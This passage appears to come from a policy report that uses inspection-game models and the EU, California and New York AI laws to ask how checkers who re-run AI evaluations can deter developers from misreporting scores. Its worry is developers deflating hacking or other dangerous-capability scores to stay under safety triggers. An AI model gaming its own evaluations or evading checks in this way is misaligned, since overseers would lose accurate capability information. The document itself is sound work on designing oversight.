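Suppose *V* is $2 million and the checker re-runs 15% of results. With the usual *G* of $10 million, *d* of 80% and *α* of 5%, the penalty has to be between $78 million and $267 million. Lying is profitable if the penalty is below this range, and honest developers leave if it is above.

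With a false-alarm rate of 20%, deterrence requires at least $98 million, but honest developers accept no more than $67 million. No penalty works. Combining the two conditions shows when one exists:

*p* ≥ (1 − *V*(*d* − *α*) / (*Gα*)) / *d*.

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, this gives a rerun probability of 50%, where the only workable penalty is $20 million. At 5%, the right-hand side is negative, so every rerun probability has a workable penalty, and the checker can keep lowering the rerun probability and raising the penalty, as Becker advises. In this example, the dividing line between the two cases is a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

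More reruns widen the range only because a flagged developer loses its gain. If it kept the gain, both limits would be inversely proportional to *p*, so raising *p* would lower both by the same proportion. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, no rerun probability would then be high enough unless taking part were worth at least $3.3 million per result.

The checker can influence *α* by choosing how large a gap to flag. The table again uses the hardest case in the 500-item test, a 3-point deflation that puts the score below a trigger and gains $10 million. The checker again re-runs 15% of results.

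| False-alarm rate | Detection power | Penalty needed to deter | Highest penalty an honest developer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | $162 million | $67 million |
| 5% | 27% | $289 million | $267 million |
| 1% | 10% | $744 million | $1.3 billion |

Only the strictest standard of evidence leaves a workable range, even though the rerun then misses nine of every ten lies. A checker that wants to rely on large penalties should therefore flag fewer results. But it then needs a very large penalty, which the court in the earlier example would seldom impose.

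A law can set a higher penalty than a voluntary scheme because a developer can escape the law only by leaving the market. But if fines are compulsory and reruns are voluntary, an honest developer has good reason to refuse reruns, which expose it to wrongful fines. A developer can also publish fewer results. So a legal penalty works best if the law also requires developers to report certain tests and allow reruns of them.

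### A second rerun before any penalty

The foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger notes that false alarms hurt both sides. One way to reduce them is to rerun the evaluation again after a flag and penalise the developer only if the second rerun also finds a suspicious gap. If the errors in the two reruns were independent, this would lower a false-alarm rate of 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but it would also lower a detection power of 80% to 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

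The errors aren't independent, because both reruns are compared with the same reported score. If the developer's run was unusually lucky, both reruns will probably show a gap. When all three runs are equally noisy and the noise is normally distributed, the false-alarm rate falls only to 8.7%, and the detection power to 69%.

This is still enough to make the voluntary scheme work. At a rerun probability of 15%, no penalty works with a single rerun and a 20% false-alarm rate. Adding a confirming rerun makes any penalty from $100 million to $153 million work. If the false-alarm rate starts at 5%, a second rerun lowers it to 1.2% and widens the range of penalties that work from $78–267 million to about $89 million–$1.1 billion.

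The lower detection power raises the threshold rerun probability modestly, from 13.2% to 14.8% for a penalty of $90 million and an initial false-alarm rate of 5%. Few results need a confirming rerun. With 1,000 honest results and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the checker would perform 150 first reruns and about 30 confirming ones.

A second rerun can't correct a mistake that the checker makes both times. If the checker's hardware or scoring program lowers every score by 5 points, it will probably flag the same honest developer twice. Another team should therefore do the second rerun, preferably on the developer's own setup. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in an audit, which could expose such a mistake before anybody imposes a penalty.

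Stigler also wants the state to reimburse the defence costs of people who are acquitted. A checker could likewise compensate developers when a second rerun clears them. This would make honest developers more willing to take part, and a developer caught lying by both reruns would receive nothing.

### Laws that could punish a false report

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Offences include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission requests it, and refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. The access provision comes closer to a legal basis for reruns than anything in the American laws below, and the maximum fine is the same for both offences.

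California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers published statements. It requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

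New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires publication of results and bans false statements, and its *Violations* (2026) sets the penalties, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Offence closest to a false evaluation report | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
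| California SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both American laws exempt a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest developer with a hidden scoring bug should therefore escape a fine even if a rerun flags its result. The EU's rule also covers negligence, so a careless developer could be fined for the same bug. That gives developers a reason to test their scoring programs, but it also makes honest developers more wary of being checked.

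In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Each law sets the same maximum penalty for failing to publish a required report as for publishing a false one. Anybody can see that a report is missing, but showing that one is false may require a rerun. A developer with an awkward result therefore runs less risk by lying about it than by withholding it.

The EU's original text also sets a lower maximum fine for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to the rule as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

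The two American AI laws wouldn't normally apply to an inflated mathematics score, because it doesn't measure catastrophic risk, but older laws might. The New York State Senate's *False advertising* (2025) defines false advertising as advertising that is "misleading in a material respect", which could include an advertisement with a false benchmark score. If the developer uses the score to sell shares, it risks criminal charges. Under the New York rule in FindLaw's *Prohibited acts constituting misdemeanor; felony* (2026), a material false statement made with intent to deceive or defraud while promoting securities is a class E felony if the offender wrongfully obtains more than $250 by it. Even without a sale, knowingly making a false statement, with intent to deceive, about facts that affect the value of a company's shares can be a misdemeanour under Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law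 Section 339-A*.

These laws can reach employees as well as companies. A criminal conviction adds to the penalty for a manager who would lose his job whatever the fine. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and a rerun shows only that the scores differ.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it carries no fine of its own. But if a company falsely claimed that an outside auditor had checked its hacking tests, California's attorney general could argue that this was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A company that openly left the accord would risk only its reputation.

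### What the maximum fines would deter

Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year, and whenever it is flagged, it pays the maximum fine and loses any gain from misreporting, but nothing else. The EU maximum is then $360 million. The table gives the threshold rerun probability for three gains, with *d* at 80% and *α* at 5%. The largest gain, $50 million, is the middle estimate given earlier of what a one-month delay costs such a developer.

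| Maximum fine | *G* = $1 million | *G* = $10 million | *G* = $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million: California, and a first violation in New York | 64.5% | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| $3 million: later violations in New York | 32.8% | 97.6% | None is high enough |
| $360 million: EU | 0.4% | 3.6% | 16.1% |

At a rerun probability of 15%, a $1 million fine deters only misreports worth less than about $128,000. By the middle estimate, the developer loses that much in under two hours of delay.

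Earlier versions of both American laws allowed larger penalties. California legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. The original New York text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), also allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the final amounts "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for the reduction. With the old maximum, a rerun probability of 12.0% would have deterred a $1 million misreport, compared with 64.5% now. Neither maximum is large enough to deter a $50 million misreport.

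One false score could lead to several violations, for instance if the developer repeats it in a safety report and in a summary for the state. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court found ten, the total penalty could reach $10 million.

The EU figures in the table are too optimistic because the actual fine may be below the maximum. The Commission must hear the company before deciding, and the fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the developer expects a tenth of the maximum, the threshold rises from 3.6% to 28.6% for a $10 million misreport and from 16.1% to 74.6% for a $50 million one. Article 101's provision on false information also applies only when the Commission has requested the information. A false score in a system card could fall under the article's general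 clause on breaking the Act's other rules, depending on which rule the developer broke.

### When lost business outweighs the fine

Lost customers can easily cost more than an American fine. Suppose the same developer keeps half its revenue after running costs, or $6 billion a year. If customers who bring in 0.05% of its revenue leave for a year, it loses $3 million, New York's highest penalty for one violation. Losing 6% of its revenue for a year would cost it as much as the EU's maximum fine. If it expects a fine of a tenth of that maximum, losing 0.6% would cost as much as the fine.

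A checker can't count on such losses. Customers may leave over an inflated score because they paid for abilities the model doesn't have, but they have less reason to resent a deflated hacking score. They also can't react to a flag unless they hear about it, and some current arrangements prevent outside assessors from publishing findings on internal models. The penalty for deflation may therefore be small in the same cases where rivals and users are least able to expose it.

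Lost trust has the drawbacks of a badly designed fine. Newspapers may report a 5-point lie as prominently as a 20-point one, so the damage may not rise with the gain from lying. A company the public already distrusts has less to lose from another scandal. And if a flag is false, a developer can recover a fine more easily than lost customers, which is a strong reason to finish the confirming rerun before publishing anything.

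Losing access to a market would be a more reliable penalty, because an authority or a large buyer could decide on it in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government contracts, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to require their AI suppliers to carry insurance for AI risks. If a flagged developer lost contracts worth 2% of its revenue for a year, it would lose $120 million, more than the $90 million penalty in the running example.

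The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) already bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. If the state could suspend a developer's filing over a confirmed false report, and New York brought in 5% of the developer's revenue, each month of suspension would cost the developer $25 million, whereas the attorney general can recover only $1 million for a first violation.

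A suspension also harms customers who rely on the model, so a regulator might hesitate to order one, much as juries hesitate over extreme sentences. A ban on new government contracts would be easier to impose because existing users could keep using the model.

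## Must the checker commit to a rerun rate in advance?

The thresholds so far are based on a fixed rerun probability that developers can count on. But a checker that decides case by case will consider whether each rerun is worth its cost, which depends on how honest it thinks developers are.

### When neither side moves first

In the running example without false alarms, the gain is $10 million, the penalty is $90 million and the detection power is 80%. The checker measures its losses in multiples of the cost of one rerun, and it loses 50 from an uncaught misreport and 10 from a caught one. A caught misreport still counts as a loss because a violation means that the inspection regime has failed, as von Stengel (2016) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The table gives the average outcome of each combination, with the developer's payoffs in millions of dollars.

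| | Developer reports honestly | Developer misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Checker re-runs | Developer 0, checker −1 | Developer −70, checker −19 |
| Checker doesn't re-run | Developer 0, checker 0 | Developer 10, checker −50 |

The −70 is the average result of a one-in-five chance of keeping $10 million and a four-in-five chance of losing $90 million. The −19 is the cost of the rerun plus the average loss from a misreport, which the rerun catches four times in five.

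No cell of the table is stable, because the checker wants to re-run only if the developer misreports, and the developer wants to misreport only if the checker doesn't re-run. In the only stable outcome, called a *mixed equilibrium*, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

The developer is indifferent between honest reporting and misreporting when the checker re-runs 12.5% of results, the threshold probability. Re-running a misreported result has an 80% chance of reducing the checker's loss from 50 to 10, so it saves 32 on average. A rerun costs 1, so the checker is indifferent between re-running a result and accepting it when one result in 32 is misreported. In equilibrium, the checker re-runs 12.5% of results, the developer misreports one in 32, and the checker loses an average of 50/32, or about 1.56, per result.

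Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, which has odd consequences.

| Change to the example | Rerun probability | Misreports | Checker's average loss per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.5% | 1 in 32 | 1.56 |
| Penalty doubled to $180 million | 6.6% | 1 in 32 | 1.56 |
| Gain doubled to $20 million | 22.7% | 1 in 32 | 1.56 |
| Rerun costs half as much | 12.5% | 1 in 64 | 0.78 |
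| Uncaught misreport costs the checker 90 | 12.5% | 1 in 64 | 1.41 |
| Detection power halved to 40% | 25.0% | 1 in 16 | 3.13 |

Doubling the penalty nearly halves the number of reruns but leaves the number of misreports unchanged. The checker saves no money overall, because the losses from catching fewer misreports cancel the savings on reruns. Uncaught misreports rise slightly, from about 28 to about 30 in every 1,000 results.

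False alarms increase misreporting because they discourage the checker from re-running results. If reruns flag 5% of honest results and each false accusation lowers the checker's payoff by 20, re-running an honest result lowers it by 2 on average instead of 1. The developer then misreports two times in 33, almost twice as often as without false alarms.

### Do penalties reduce misreporting at all?

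In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to attack deterrence theory in general. He compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with deciding whether to speed when police may be about. The chance of rain doesn't depend on what people do, but police patrol less if nobody speeds. He calls treating police like weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island until he found a footprint. He accuses Becker, among others, of this fallacy.

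Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that a harsher penalty leaves crime unchanged at equilibrium and reduces enforcement. Rewarding good behaviour has the same effect. The $20 million reward for confirmed results discussed earlier would lower the rerun probability from 12.5% to 10.4%, and developers would still misreport one result in 32. To reduce crime, Tsebelis argues, a government has to change the payoffs of the police. For reruns, that means lowering the checker's cost of a rerun or raising its loss from an uncaught misreport, as in two rows of the table.

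Tsebelis accepts that a harsher penalty works in the short run. Offenders hold back at first, the police notice and relax, and offending returns to its old level. He also argues that this result can arise without anyone calculating or randomizing, either among many police officers and drivers whose payoffs differ slightly or among people who switch to whatever has worked better lately. "One in 32" could therefore describe the share of developers who misreport, with each developer making a definite choice.

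The two sides might not settle at these rates. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a similar game between two AI models in training, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to check the answers. They find that the models generally don't settle at the mixed equilibrium. They therefore let a third program keep adjusting both models' rewards, and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming tests. A checker and its developers could likewise alternate between periods of many misreports and periods of many reruns, with 12.5% and one in 32 only as rough averages. Constantly adjusting penalties would be a poor remedy, because a company can foresee an adjustment, while a model in training changes only gradually.

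*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) is the most direct reply to Tsebelis. It shows that his claim fails if the policy-maker moves first. If both sides move at once, the claim holds only for small changes in payoffs, and only if the players choose between separate options, such as lying or not lying, rather than from a continuous range.

The effect of raising the penalty depends on the size of the increase. In the running example, a developer facing a $2 million penalty always misreports, because misreporting is profitable even if the checker re-runs everything. With a $3 million penalty, misreporting is unprofitable if a rerun is certain, and the developer misreports only one time in 32. Raising the penalty further does not change that rate.

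A shortage of staff also limits Tsebelis's claim. Suppose the checker has enough specialists to re-run only 10% of results. At a penalty of $90 million, 10% is below the threshold, so developers misreport every time. Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold to 6.6%, which the checker can manage, and misreporting falls to one in 32. Since specialists are scarce, this case may be more common than the one Tsebelis describes.

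Weissing and Ostrom (1991) also defended Tsebelis in *Crime and Punishment*, judging that his criticism of decision theory had survived the commentaries on it. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) added two models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies, and got the same result in both. But neither paper answers the point about who moves first. A larger penalty deters misreporting if the checker's rerun rate is fixed, but it leads the checker to re-run fewer results if the checker does so only when it expects to find something.

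### Announcing the rate first

Maschler showed in 1966 that a checker does better when it moves first by announcing its strategy. Von Stengel proves this for any two-by-two game with the circular preferences described above, provided that the checker prefers legal behaviour when it inspects at the threshold rate. He proves it by calculating the checker's loss at each rate it could announce.

| Announced rerun probability | Developer's best reply | Checker's average loss per result |
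|---|---|---|
| 0% | Misreport | 50 |
| 12% | Misreport | 46.3 |
| 12.5% | Either | 0.125 if the developer is honest, 46.1 if not |
| 13% | Report honestly | 0.13 |
| 25% | Report honestly | 0.25 |
| 100% | Report honestly | 1 |

Below the threshold, the developer misreports every time, and extra reruns reduce the checker's loss only slightly. Above it, the developer is honest and the checker's only loss comes from the reruns, so every additional one is wasted. The best rate is exactly 12.5%, the same as without commitment, but with commitment the developer reports honestly. The checker's average loss falls 92%, from 1.56 to 0.125.

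The rerun rate is the same with or without commitment because it depends only on the developer's payoffs. An uncommitted checker re-runs results only if enough of them are false to make it worthwhile, whereas a committed checker does so because it said it would. The developer gets zero on average either way, so in this model it has no reason to oppose the announcement. It also couldn't commit first itself because, as von Stengel points out, it can't openly declare that it will break the rules.

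Commitment also restores the effect of penalties. If the penalty doubles, the checker can announce a rerun rate of 6.6% instead of 12.5%. This cuts its cost by almost half and still deters all misreporting.

At a rerun rate of exactly 12.5%, the developer is indifferent between honesty and misreporting, and the result depends on its choosing honesty. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what is better for the inspector. Von Stengel justifies this by arguing that the developer must be honest at 12.5% in any equilibrium. If it sometimes misreported at that rate, the checker could make honesty strictly better for the developer by announcing a slightly higher rate. A rate still closer to 12.5% would always be better for the checker, so it would have no best rate to announce and there would be no equilibrium.

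A real checker doesn't need this argument. If it announces 13%, a misreport costs the developer $400,000 on average, and the checker pays only 0.005 more per result than at the threshold. As in the example from Das and colleagues, a tiny margin above the threshold is enough when the checker knows the payoffs exactly.

Commitment is risky when the checker doesn't know the penalty. If it commits to 15% but has overestimated the penalty, as in the earlier example where the true threshold was 17.9%, developers misreport every time. The checker then loses about 45 per result, compared with 1.56 in the equilibrium without commitment. A checker that hadn't committed would rerun more results as soon as it noticed the misreporting. Setting the rate too high does much less harm, since even at 25% the checker loses only 0.25 per result. The checker should therefore choose a generous rate and announce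 in advance when it will review that rate.

In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) extend the idea to inspections with false alarms, and mention that various international safeguards systems already work this way. Their inspector announces the whole test procedure, including which measurements will raise an alarm. The inspector chooses the false-alarm rate at which the inspectee expects to gain no more by breaking the rules than by following them.

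This suggests that a checker that commits to a rerun rate can be more lenient about which gaps it flags. Suppose it has announced a 15% rerun probability for the 500-item test and needs to deter a 10-point deflation that gains the developer $10 million. It could raise the flagging threshold from 4.8 points to 8.7. A rerun would then catch about two-thirds of these lies, which is still enough to deter them, and the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 0.13%. Smaller deflations would be easier to get away with, so the rule suits only models that score well above the trigger. The checker also has to commit to the flagging rule in advance, along with the rerun rate, because the developer's risk depends on both.

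### A model of audits with and without disclosure

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest model to date in AI, in which an auditor tests whether a company has properly removed the traces of personal data from an AI model. In many countries people can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on the data still carries traces of it. *Machine unlearning* removes those traces without retraining the model from scratch. It makes the model less accurate, so the company would rather not do it thoroughly.

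The company chooses how much of the data's influence to leave in the model, a quantity Lin and colleagues call *ε*. The auditor chooses a number of tests, *m*, and pays for each. The chance of catching the company is 1 − e^(−*mε*), so with an *ε* of 0.5, four tests have an 86% chance of catching it. A company that fails even one test pays a fine and has to repeat the deletion properly. In the undisclosed version, which they regard as prevailing practice, both sides choose at the same time. In the disclosed version, the auditor announces the number of tests first.

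They prove that the auditor always does better with disclosure, as in Maschler's game. But the auditor's payoff includes revenue from fines, so commitment can reduce compliance. An auditor that cares enough about revenue compared with deletion announces fewer tests than it would run without disclosure. The company then deletes less thoroughly, and the auditor saves on tests and collects more in fines. Without disclosure, the auditor can't influence the company's choice, so it sets the number of tests by revenue and cost alone.

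Lin and colleagues also simulated the game, using a small model that recognises handwritten digits to estimate how much unlearning reduces accuracy. Disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41%. Their headline figure of 2,549% compares disclosed audits with those of an auditor that ignores how the company will react. These percentages may be large partly because the auditor's payoff started small, since it equals the fines minus the cost of tests and the harm from poor deletion.

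The model also supports Hirshleifer and Rasmusen on continuous choices. Even with undisclosed audits, a higher fine makes the company delete more thoroughly, although the effect soon levels off. The higher fine increases deletion partly because the auditor keeps the fine and so has more reason to test, but the equations imply that it would still increase deletion if the auditor's reward for each detection stayed fixed. A developer that can choose the size of its misreport may respond to penalties similarly.

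In other respects, misreporting is closer to Maschler's game. No number of tests can bring about perfect unlearning in this model, because it would be too expensive, but a developer can always report the true score. The warning about fines still applies to reruns. A checker that kept every $90 million penalty and cared only about money would announce a rate just below 12.5%, so that developers would misreport and it would collect about $9 million per result. Paying a checker for each misreport it catches therefore gives it a reason to allow misreporting if it has committed to a rate, although the same payment would encourage an uncommitted checker to look for misreports.

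### Why an announced rate is hard to keep

Once the announced rerun rate has made every developer honest, the checker would rather not do the reruns, because each one costs money and finds nothing. Von Stengel notes that the inspector's advantage requires the power to commit, because otherwise the inspector wouldn't inspect a party that behaves legally. Developers can foresee this, and if they expect the checker to stop, the announcement has no effect and both sides are back in the game without commitment.

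The checker has a reason to resist the temptation to skip reruns, because it loses as much from one uncaught misreport as it saves by skipping the reruns for 400 results. But the people who decide on its budget may not be persuaded. With 1,000 results a year, they pay for 125 reruns and read that every score was correct. They can't tell from any number of clean reruns whether the reruns deter misreporting or nobody wanted to misreport in the first place. Such a record would not be unusual. *Compliance Quantified*, a textbook on data verification, notes in its chapter *Inspector Leadership* (1996) that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. The chapter deals with inspectors who announce their strategy "in a credible way".

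An announced rerun rate deters less if developers doubt it. If they think there is a 20% chance that the checker has secretly stopped, an announced rate of 12.5% deters them only as much as a 10% rate they fully believed. To get the full effect of a 12.5% rate, the checker would have to announce 15.6%, or 25% if developers thought there was a 50% chance that the reruns had stopped.

Developers also can't easily tell from experience whether the checker is rerunning results at the rate it promised. At a rate of 12.5%, a developer that reports 40 results a year should expect five reruns. But even if the checker picks results randomly at that rate, the developer will see two or fewer reruns in about 11% of years, so one year with few reruns is only weak evidence that the checker broke its promise.

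### Ways to make the rate credible

As a remedy, von Stengel mentions a public random draw, a "roulette wheel" that decides with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. He suggests that a treaty could set an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomisation device. For reruns, each developer would first file its result and receive a number from 1 to 1,000. An official would then draw a second number from the same range in public. The checker would add the two numbers, subtract 1,000 if the total was above 1,000, and re-run the evaluation if the answer was 130 or less. The 13% rate would be public from the start, and anybody could confirm it. Everyone could also see which results the checker had to re-run, but only once it was too late to change a report.

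A draw makes it obvious if the checker skips a rerun, but it doesn't force the checker to do one or show whether the checker did it carefully. Hurried reruns with a detection power of 40% deter no better than half as many careful reruns with a detection power of 80%.

A legal duty would give someone the right to complain when the checker skips a selected result. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate a model, which is weaker than a duty because the Commission can stop using it without breaking the law. A rate written into law could become outdated, because *G*, *F* and *d* change faster than legislation. A law that sets a minimum rate and lets the checker raise it would avoid the worst case, in which a rate that has become too low stays in force for years.

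The checker is less tempted to stop doing reruns if it has funds that it may spend only on them, because skipping a rerun then saves it almost nothing. Tsebelis recommends this kind of change in the enforcer's payoffs, and it helps even if the checker can't commit to a rerun rate. If the effective cost of a rerun fell from 1 to 0.1, misreports in the equilibrium without commitment would fall from one in 32 to one in 320. The cost wouldn't fall that far in practice, because a specialist who re-runs a hacking test can't do other work at the same time.

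A fixed fund can also run short. If the number of reported results doubles, money for a 13% rate pays for only 6.5%, well below the threshold. Revenue from a fee on every reported result would grow with the workload. At the $50,000 per rerun assumed earlier, a 13% rate requires a fee of $6,500 per result. Honest and dishonest developers would pay the same fee, so it wouldn't affect whether they report honestly, though it might lead them to report fewer results if reporting is voluntary.

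Outside review of the checker is the only one of these remedies that deals with careless reruns. A reviewer could examine the checker's records and repeat some of its reruns. But a reviewer who never finds a problem is also tempted to stop, so the reviewer has the same problem as the checker, on a smaller scale.

The reviewer could reduce this difficulty by planting false results among the real ones, with the help of developers who agree to submit them. The plants would show how often the checker's reruns catch a misreport, which is otherwise hard to learn when everybody is honest. Re-running results would also be worth its cost even if no developer ever lied, provided that the checker lost as much by missing a plant as by missing a real misreport and that more than one result in 32 were a plant.

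A public draw and a fee per result seem the best place to start, because together they make skipped reruns visible and largely remove the motive for skipping them. Both depend on the developer's cooperation unless a law or contract requires it. For example, Transluce couldn't credibly promise to re-run 13% of OpenAI's internal evaluations, because OpenAI decides which ones Transluce may see.

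## How should a limited number of reruns be spread over results and releases?

A developer usually reports more than one score. Suppose it files 40 results with a new model and the checker has the budget for five reruns. If the checker picks the five at random after the developer has filed, each result has a 12.5% chance of being rerun, which is exactly the threshold in the running example without false alarms. But some results may warrant a higher chance than others, the budget may cover fewer than five reruns, and the developer may file its results in several releases, months apart.

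### Five reruns for 40 results

Nuclear inspectors have the same sampling problem when they check the seals on casks of spent reactor fuel. Avenhaus and Krieger give the formula for it. If *r* of *M* items are false and the inspectors draw *n* items at random, the sample contains at least one false item with probability

1 − (1 − *n*/*M*)(1 − *n*/(*M* − 1)) … (1 − *n*/(*M* − *r* + 1)).

Each factor is the chance that the sample misses one more false item, given that the earlier ones were also missed. For a single false item, the formula reduces to *n*/*M*, which is 5/40 here.

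The formula assumes that an inspector who looks at a broken seal always notices the break. In the running example, a rerun misses one misreport in five, so the checker must also allow for misreports that it reruns but doesn't catch. If two of the 40 results are misreports, the sample has a 76.3% chance of containing neither, a 22.4% chance of containing one, and a 1.3% chance of containing both. The probability that both escape detection is therefore 0.763 + 0.224 × 0.2 + 0.013 × 0.2², or 80.8%.

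The table shows how the developer fares with one, two and five misreports, each worth $10 million. In the fourth column, if the checker flags even one misreport, the developer loses the gains from all of them and pays a $90 million penalty. In the last column, it loses only the gains from the results the checker flags, and pays the $90 million once.

| Misreports | Sample contains at least one | Checker flags at least one | Average profit if a flag costs all gains | Average profit if a flag costs only that result's gain |
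|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 19.2% | −$1.1 million | $0.7 million |
| 5 | 50.7% | 42.3% | −$9.2 million | $6.9 million |

If a single flag makes the developer lose all its gains from misreporting, a lone misreport is the hardest to deter, so a checker that deters it also deters misreporting more results. If the developer keeps the gains from misreports the checker didn't find, larger numbers of misreports are harder to deter, and five are more profitable than one. The checker can approximate the first, stricter rule by re-running a developer's other 35 results after confirming a flag. It can also penalise each false result separately, so that each misreport breaks even regardless of how many there are.

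A single misreport is also the realistic worry for dangerous capabilities, because a developer may need to falsify only its hacking score. Similarly, one broken seal on a cask is enough to cause concern. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements, and one element contains about 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb.

The number of reruns needed to expose a single lie therefore grows with the number of results, whereas a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. If five reruns have a 10% chance of exposing a single lie among 40 results, they have only a 1% chance among 400. A small sample works for large reports only if the developer has to falsify a fixed share of its results. If an eighth of the results are false, five reruns have roughly a 40% chance of exposing at least one, whether the report contains 40 results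 or 400.

A developer can exploit a fixed number of reruns by padding its report. If it splits its tests into subtests and files 80 results instead of 40, five reruns give each result only a 6.25% chance of being checked, and a misreport earns $5 million on average. A checker can avoid this by promising to rerun a fixed share of results instead of a fixed number, though it then pays to rerun the padding too. It would be cheaper to agree in advance which tests count as separate results.

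The developer also gains more from misreporting some of the 40 results than others. Suppose four of them measure dangerous capabilities, and misreporting any one of these is worth $50 million, compared with $2 million for each of the other 36. With the usual penalty and detection power, the thresholds are 44.6% for the four and 2.7% for the rest. A checker that uses these two rates needs 2.8 reruns on average, compared with almost 18 if it applies the 44.6% rate to all 40 results.

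### A budget too small for everyone

Suppose the checker receives 1,000 results a year from many developers and can re-run 100 of them. If the threshold is 12.5% for every result and the checker spreads its reruns evenly, each result has a 10% chance of a rerun. That is too low to deter anybody, so every result may still be false. But if the checker picks 800 results at random, announces that it will re-run 12.5% of those and leaves the other 200 alone, only the 200 remain open to misreporting.

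Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, give an example with 100 citizens, of whom half would never commit a crime and half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check at random, everybody has an even chance of escaping, and 50 people commit a crime. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed people who are inclined to crime commit one. Eye color is unrelated to crime in this example, so the police halve the crime rate by treating two groups that are equally inclined to crime differently, without misleading anyone about the risk.

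Whether concentrating checks helps depends on how people respond to each increase in checking. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, and that the group with fewer checks may still get some. The table applies their result to the 100 reruns and shows how many of the 1,000 results remain open to misreporting in two cases. In the first, every threshold is 12.5%. In the second, half the results have a threshold of 5% and half have a threshold of 25%, and the checker can't tell which are which. A developer exactly at its threshold counts as honest.

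| Use of the 100 reruns | All thresholds 12.5% | Half 5%, half 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all results | 1,000 | 500 |
| 12.5% of 800 results, none of the other 200 | 200 | 600 |
| 25% of 250 results, 5% of the other 750 | 750 | 375 |

When thresholds are mixed, the best plan gives every result at least a 5% chance of a rerun, which is enough to deter the easier half, and uses the remaining reruns on a random quarter of the results. The plan that works best for identical thresholds is the worst of the three here. A checker that knows little about the thresholds could therefore do harm by concentrating its reruns at the wrong rates.

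The checker should spread reruns evenly if each extra percentage point of rerun probability deters fewer developers than the one before. Suppose every developer misreports when there are no reruns, and the share who misreport halves with every five points of rerun probability. At an even 10%, a quarter of developers misreport. If the checker instead sets the probability at 20% for half the developers and zero for the rest, just over half of all developers misreport.

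Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school exams to policing speeding drivers and concludes that incentives should be concentrated where the desired action is hardest for people. For pupils who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover. For reruns, the equivalent would be tests where honest reporting would hurt the developer, such as hacking tests for a model near a trigger. Spreading reruns thinly over these tests would not deter misreporting, so a checker with few reruns should announce which of these results it will cover.

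Concentrating checks on one group works only if its members can't move to an unchecked one. Eeckhout and colleagues chose eye color for this reason. If the checker announces that it will cover mathematics tests, a developer that wants a good score for its advertising can inflate a programming score instead. A developer that wants to escape safeguards against hacking can't switch in this way, because a false biology score doesn't help it. But the results for which concentration works best are also the ones a checker should be least willing to leave unchecked, since deterring nine false hacking scores would not justify announcing that nobody will check the tenth.

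Drawing the group by developer or by release avoids some of this, because a company can't easily become a different company. It could postpone a release until a period when the checker isn't covering it, but by the middle estimate given earlier, a month's delay costs a large developer $50 million, far more than the $10 million it would gain from the lie. But there are only a few leading developers, so leaving one out at random leaves out a large part of the market.

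Belgian police use a scheme of this kind against speeding. They announce which section of motorway they will monitor and during which six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic or the radar's exact location. They have two radar machines in the province that Eeckhout and colleagues studied, and may keep one for unannounced checks. A checker could likewise announce which releases it will cover, and draw the individual results to rerun only after the developer has filed them.

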